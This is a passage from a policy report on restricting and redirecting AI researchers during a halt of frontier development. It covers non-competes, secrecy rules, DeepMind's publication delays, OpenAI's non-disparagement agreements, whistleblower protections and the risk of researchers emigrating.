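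The reply is convincing for the few hundred people that verification might need, but it does not justify paying every former researcher to stay in practice. Inspectors will retire, so some would have to train successors. A rival government might also mistake the inspectorate for a frontier team kept in reserve, and American analysts made that kind of mistake about Iraq's engineers. Letting foreign auditors check the inspectors' work and access to chips would be better evidence of the group's purpose than a promise.

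### Freedom, wrongdoing, resentment and emigration

| Measure | Possible benefit | Main cost | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-competes | Delays a move by months | Lower pay and fewer start-ups | Evidence from ordinary workers; analogy for a closure |
| Confidentiality clauses | Discourage people from copying files | May silence people who see wrongdoing | Evidence from court cases; little on remembered know-how |
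| Classification | Imposes a lifelong duty of secrecy | Less freedom to publish | Analogy with nuclear and intelligence work |
| Export rules | Keep some secrets from some foreign staff | Harder to hire from abroad | Mostly analogy |
| Travel limits | Keep people within reach of the state | Loss of liberty; earlier emigration | Analogy with Iraq; no measured results from China |
| Research bans and monitoring | Slow progress everywhere | Surveillance; less academic freedom | Analogy with arms control |
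| Paid redirection | Provides income and official contact | Expense; keeps skills in use | Survey evidence from Russia; analogy for AI |

DeepMind's experience provides limited evidence of how researchers react when they can publish less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month delay for some sensitive papers. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules. However, staff also blamed low morale, cash offers from rivals and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear how much the publication rules mattered.

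Secrecy can also protect employers from criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story. A Californian law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. The MIRI draft goes further and would void any confidentiality agreement that prevented someone from reporting a violation. This exception matters most after a closure, because former staff may be the only outsiders who know that someone has secretly restarted the work.

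Badly designed restrictions can also create grievances that make a leak more likely. In South Africa, most of the anger was about money. Researchers on garden leave at DeepMind receive full pay, yet some told a former director, Nando de Freitas, that they were in despair about the wait. Generous pay may therefore not be enough for people who fear their field will move on without them. Letting them do approved research while they wait would help, though it would also keep their skills fresh.

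Restrictions in one country may drive people to another. Critics of DeepMind's non-competes have warned of this, but no figures are available on how many researchers emigrated because of them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that Western countries should keep researchers through better funding and a sense of civic purpose, alongside carefully designed security safeguards, rather than copy China's controls. Emigration would matter most if one country stopped frontier work alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. It would catch up sooner if it could hire the Americans who had lost their jobs.
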